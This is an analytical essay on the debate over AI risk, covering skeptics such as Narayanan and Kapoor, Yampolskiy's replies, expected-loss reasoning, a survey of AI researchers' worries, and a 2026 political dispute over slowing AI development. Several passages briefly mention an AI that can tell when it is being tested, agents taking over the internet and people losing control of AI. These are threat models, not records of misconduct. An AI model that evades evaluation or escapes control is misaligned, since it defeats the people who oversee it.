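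They also argue that drastic measures against superintelligence could do harm. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical blog post by oliviahelens, they advise governments to try to reduce uncertainty and build resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They warn that if AI turns out to be normal, policies designed to control a superintelligence will make things worse. Suppose a government allows only three licensed companies to build powerful models. That might be sensible if the main danger were an escaped superintelligence. But if the main dangers are fraud and monopoly, the policy gives three companies a great deal of power and may make the danger of monopoly worse.

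A reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, points out that this argument does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes and lost jobs, so it is not an argument against AI regulation as a whole.

The prediction is the weakest of the three parts, because a technology can be normal today and stop being normal later. In a 2023 commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, a writer similarly called AI an incremental step in the growing role of mathematics and data. The writer credited AI's scientific discoveries to the scientists who had recast old problems in forms that AI could handle. That description was fair in 2023 but no longer fitted mathematics three years later. The blogger oliviahelens thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labor market will be unrecognizable in 2035, but considers it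 more important to ask whether AI *might* change human life more than any earlier technology did. Someone can accept Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast as the most likely one and still want to prepare for the alternative.

### Preparing for something that may be far off

In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, uses the label "Too Far" for the argument that superintelligence is too distant to worry about now. He replies that it could arrive sooner than expected, and that making it safe might take longer than building it. If superintelligence is forty years away and reliable methods of control will take thirty-five years to develop, researchers have only five years to spare.

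Preparation can also start too early. A researcher who set out in 2006 to make AGI safe could not have known that the leading systems of 2026 would be large language models, and might have spent years on a design that nobody used. Work on problems that any advanced AI would raise, such as how to test a system that can tell when it is being tested, is more likely to stay useful.

Some people justify early work with an expected-loss calculation, which multiplies the size of a loss by its probability. Suppose there is a 1% chance that AI will kill 800 million people, a tenth of humanity, this century. The expected loss is 8 million lives. If a $1 billion research programme lowers the chance to 0.99%, it saves 80,000 lives in expectation. Suppose the same money spent on a present problem would certainly save 50,000 lives. The research still saves more lives in expectation, although there is only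 a 1 in 10,000 chance that it will make any difference.

The main objection is that somebody has to invent the inputs. A 1% risk is not outlandish, since the median LEAP expert gave a 2% chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity even if progress is slow. But the college graduates FRI surveyed put the risk of extinction from AI at 2% or at 1 in 30 million, depending on how FRI asked. If the risk in the example were 1 in 30 million, the same proportional cut would save about a quarter of a life. Nobody knows how to measure whether research has cut the risk by a hundredth, and some safety research might raise it by helping companies build more capable systems. If the imagined loss is large enough, the method will justify spending to prevent almost any disaster somebody can describe.

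The calculation still helps identify what two people disagree about. With these figures, the research is the better choice only if the risk is above about 0.6%. A skeptic who accepts the other figures therefore has to defend a probability rather than a date such as "not before 2050".

Michael Shermer, the founder of *Skeptic* magazine, disputes how probable an AI disaster is. Yampolskiy quotes him as objecting that every doomsday scenario needs a long sequence of "if-then contingencies", and that the failure of any one would prevent the disaster. If each of five steps has a 50% chance, the whole sequence has about a 3% chance. If each has a 90% chance, the sequence has a 59% chance, so a disaster that needs many steps isn't necessarily improbable. Yampolskiy thinks there are many separate routes to a dangerous AI, including someone building it on purpose, so ruling out one route leaves the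 others open.

### What AI researchers worry about most

A survey from University College London seems to support putting present harms first. In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues emailed 99,516 researchers who had published AI papers. They analyzed 4,260 responses in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), the survey in which 51% called AGI inevitable. When asked what one thing most worried them about AI, only 3% named existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival. Slightly more (5%) named hype. The most common answers were malicious use (11%), misuse (10%) and misinformation (9%).

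O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology. They argue that a few powerful people dominate the debate with extreme promises and threats, which may alienate the public and discourage it from taking part in decisions about AI. They want policymakers and researchers to work on harms that already concern the public instead of speculating about future ones.

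Survey data show that researchers and the public share many concerns about AI. One survey asked researchers about a list of possible harms taken from a 2023 survey by Britain's Office for National Statistics. Both groups' top three were disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* gives the researchers' figures as 77%, 65% and 59%. The groups disagreed far more about benefits. Thirty-six percent of the British public did not think AI could improve people's lives, compared with fewer than 1% of researchers.

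The 3% figure is the share of researchers who named existential risk as their greatest worry, so it doesn't measure how many take that risk seriously. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance, like the median respondent in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, could easily worry more about misinformation, which is already happening.

The figure also depends on how O'Donovan and colleagues sorted the answers. They had separate categories for alignment and control (4%), advanced AI (2%), safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1%). Adding these to existential risk gives up to 12%, more than any single category in the survey, although some answers may have counted in more than one. The misuse categories combined would be larger still, at nearly a quarter of answers. However the answers are grouped, most researchers in 2024 thought first of something other than human extinction.

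Among researchers who thought AGI was inevitable, 5% were most worried about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. Those who disagreed were more likely to name hype as their main worry (10%, compared with 2%). Even among researchers who thought AGI was inevitable, few put existential risk or alignment first, so people can accept that part of a radical forecast and still give priority to present harms.

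The survey provides no direct evidence that talk of extinction alienates people, because O'Donovan and colleagues questioned researchers, not the public, and did not test how anyone reacts to such warnings. In the American polls of 2026, majorities wanted AI to slow down, which suggests that many people had heard the warnings and formed an opinion, though it does not show that they had a say in the matter.

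O'Donovan and colleagues also criticize AI Impacts for asking researchers for the probability of extinction, because they think this treats guesses as expert knowledge and hides uncertainty. They are partly right, since the probabilities changed with the wording of the question. But asking people only for their greatest worry also leaves out information, including what their second greatest worry is.

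### Doubt and alarm as political tools

In the same survey, researchers at companies were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks. They may know more about how the systems work, but they also have more to lose from regulation.

Yampolskiy treats conflicts of interest as one of several causes of skepticism about AI risk, along with ignorance of the literature and expertise in the wrong subject. He compares AI companies with tobacco companies, which assured the public for years that cigarettes were safe, and with oil companies, which rejected concerns about the climate despite knowing better. He also lists 35 objections in six groups, covering priorities, technical matters, safety research, ethics, bias and miscellaneous matters. The objections about priorities include "Something Else is More Important", and the technical ones include the claims that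 superintelligence is impossible and that people can always turn a machine off.

Seth Baum, who worked with Goertzel on the AGI-09 survey, had already considered how skepticism about superintelligence could become a political tool. He distinguished intellectual skepticism, which aims at the truth, from skepticism politicized for some other purpose, such as avoiding regulation. Baum thought that most skepticism about superintelligence was honest, but he saw how a company could copy the tobacco industry, which delayed new rules by keeping the safety of smoking in dispute, without having to prove that smoking was safe.

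The comparison is a fair warning about motives, but it doesn't help much in deciding who is right. Scientists could compare death rates among smokers and non-smokers, but nobody can yet make a similar comparison for superintelligence. Yampolskiy allows for this by using "denial" for people who see no risk in existing AI and the milder "skepticism" for doubts about future systems. But he measures both against a consensus in the AI safety community, which many people joined because they were already worried. He also discounts the doubts of AI researchers who don't specialize in safety, though the same reasoning would give less weight to their 5% estimate of the risk of extinction.

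Skeptics make the opposite charge, that AI companies benefit from alarm because warning that a product might destroy the world also advertises how powerful it is. The Associated Press's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) mentions this suspicion and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. Alex Bores, a New York legislator who wants stricter rules for AI, complained that technology companies often say one thing in public and pay lobbyists to do the opposite. Axios reports that he cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits.

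Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), an early reply, points out that worry about superintelligence did not start in Silicon Valley. Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the theory, and the philosopher David Chalmers and the physicist Stephen Hawking endorsed it before technology billionaires did. This rules out marketing as the origin of the idea, but companies may still repeat it for that reason.

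Better evidence comes from what companies and their staff give up. According to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), OpenAI stopped training its latest models for two weeks in August 2026, which is hard to explain as marketing. But in February Anthropic had dropped a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks, arguing that if it stopped, less cautious rivals would dominate the industry. The record is mixed, and a danger could be real even if a company has commercial reasons to talk about it.

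### The slowdown debate of 2026

*Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 statement by employees of the leading AI companies, had 1,171 signatories at one count and 1,386 at a later one. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories wanted the US government to help make a coordinated slowdown possible, though The Straits Times described the statement as a call for the slowdown itself. The statement gave no date for superintelligence.

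On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years training models there and at OpenAI, and he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He wrote that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was not a "marketing stunt". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the risk of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10%. He considered the risk from current models low, but said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for controlling a superintelligence.

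Others also called for a slower pace. Two days before Coxon's announcement, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki had written that no company had solved the problems of control and monitoring well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer. Amodei followed with an essay. According to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), he worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that slowing down would be worth the drawbacks. In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed suspending AI development until the government created a federal regulator.

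President Donald Trump replied on September 14 in a series of social media posts. He called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and compared it to the "Global Warming Scam". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. In *I am the Hoax Buster*, Basu (2026) connects the posts to a theory already popular among Trump's allies in Silicon Valley. David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, had blamed the alarm on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex". He and his podcast co-hosts had also suggested that the latest warnings were a coordinated "psyop" linked to the coming election and to competition from open-source AI.

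This was politicized skepticism of the kind Baum had warned about, but cruder than that of the tobacco companies, which exploited real gaps in the science. In the posts that RTL Today and ABC News quote, Trump did not mention that experts put AGI decades away or that superforecasters doubted explosive growth. He couldn't easily have used such doubts, because he was also arguing that AI was too important for the United States to lose its lead over China.

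Trump and his allies therefore relied on doubt about whether AI is dangerous, not about whether human-level AI is possible, when it will come or whether it will rapidly improve itself. The clearest example is Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. He called the risks of AI overblown, yet Axios lists him among industry leaders who spoke that month of AGI's arrival. On the day Coxon resigned, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't, an argument that doesn't require doubting any part of the forecasts.

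| Person or group | Doubt they relied on | What they accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor | That AI will become superintelligent in the foreseeable future | AI could transform society, as electricity did |
| Trump | That AI is dangerous | AI is vital to competition with China |
| Huang | That AI is dangerous | AGI is arriving |
| Bessent | None of the four | Falling behind China in AI would be disastrous |
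| Signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* | None of the four, though they were unsure how fast progress would be | AI progress might outrun human control |
| Coxon and Hubinger | None of the four | Superintelligence could kill everyone |

Supporters of a slowdown had doubts too, but about whether companies could control what they were building. Neither side's case depended on surveys of when researchers expect AGI. A new survey that moved the median date to 2100 would not have changed Bessent's fear of losing to China or the fact that Hugging Face was attacked.

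Trump's position then softened. At the end of September he announced that he and the heads of AI companies had signed an accord providing for internal and external reviews of the technology. The accord left much to the companies, as the title of Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) indicates. In November he told CBS that the risks were manageable, which meant he no longer denied that they existed. He also said that he didn't "mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) adds that he was open to working with Democrats on safeguards, though it was unclear how strict these would be.

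Some people who work on AI changed their minds too. Matthew Rahtz of Google, who signed the July statement, had spent three years evaluating what AI could do and still found the recent pace "a shock". Stephanie Chan, another signatory from Google, wrote that progress had surprised her every few months, no matter how often she updated her predictions. In March 2025 Todd argued there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing the hype of AI company leaders. He now thinks he was too cautious. The title of Croxton's November article quotes a similar admission.

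Rahtz, Chan and Todd already took advanced AI seriously, so their surprise doesn't mean that people who once answered "never" have changed their minds. They mainly revised their views on how fast AI would advance, while Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, revised his view of the danger. According to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026), he had come to see a "meaningful risk" that people would irreversibly lose control of AI in the very near term.
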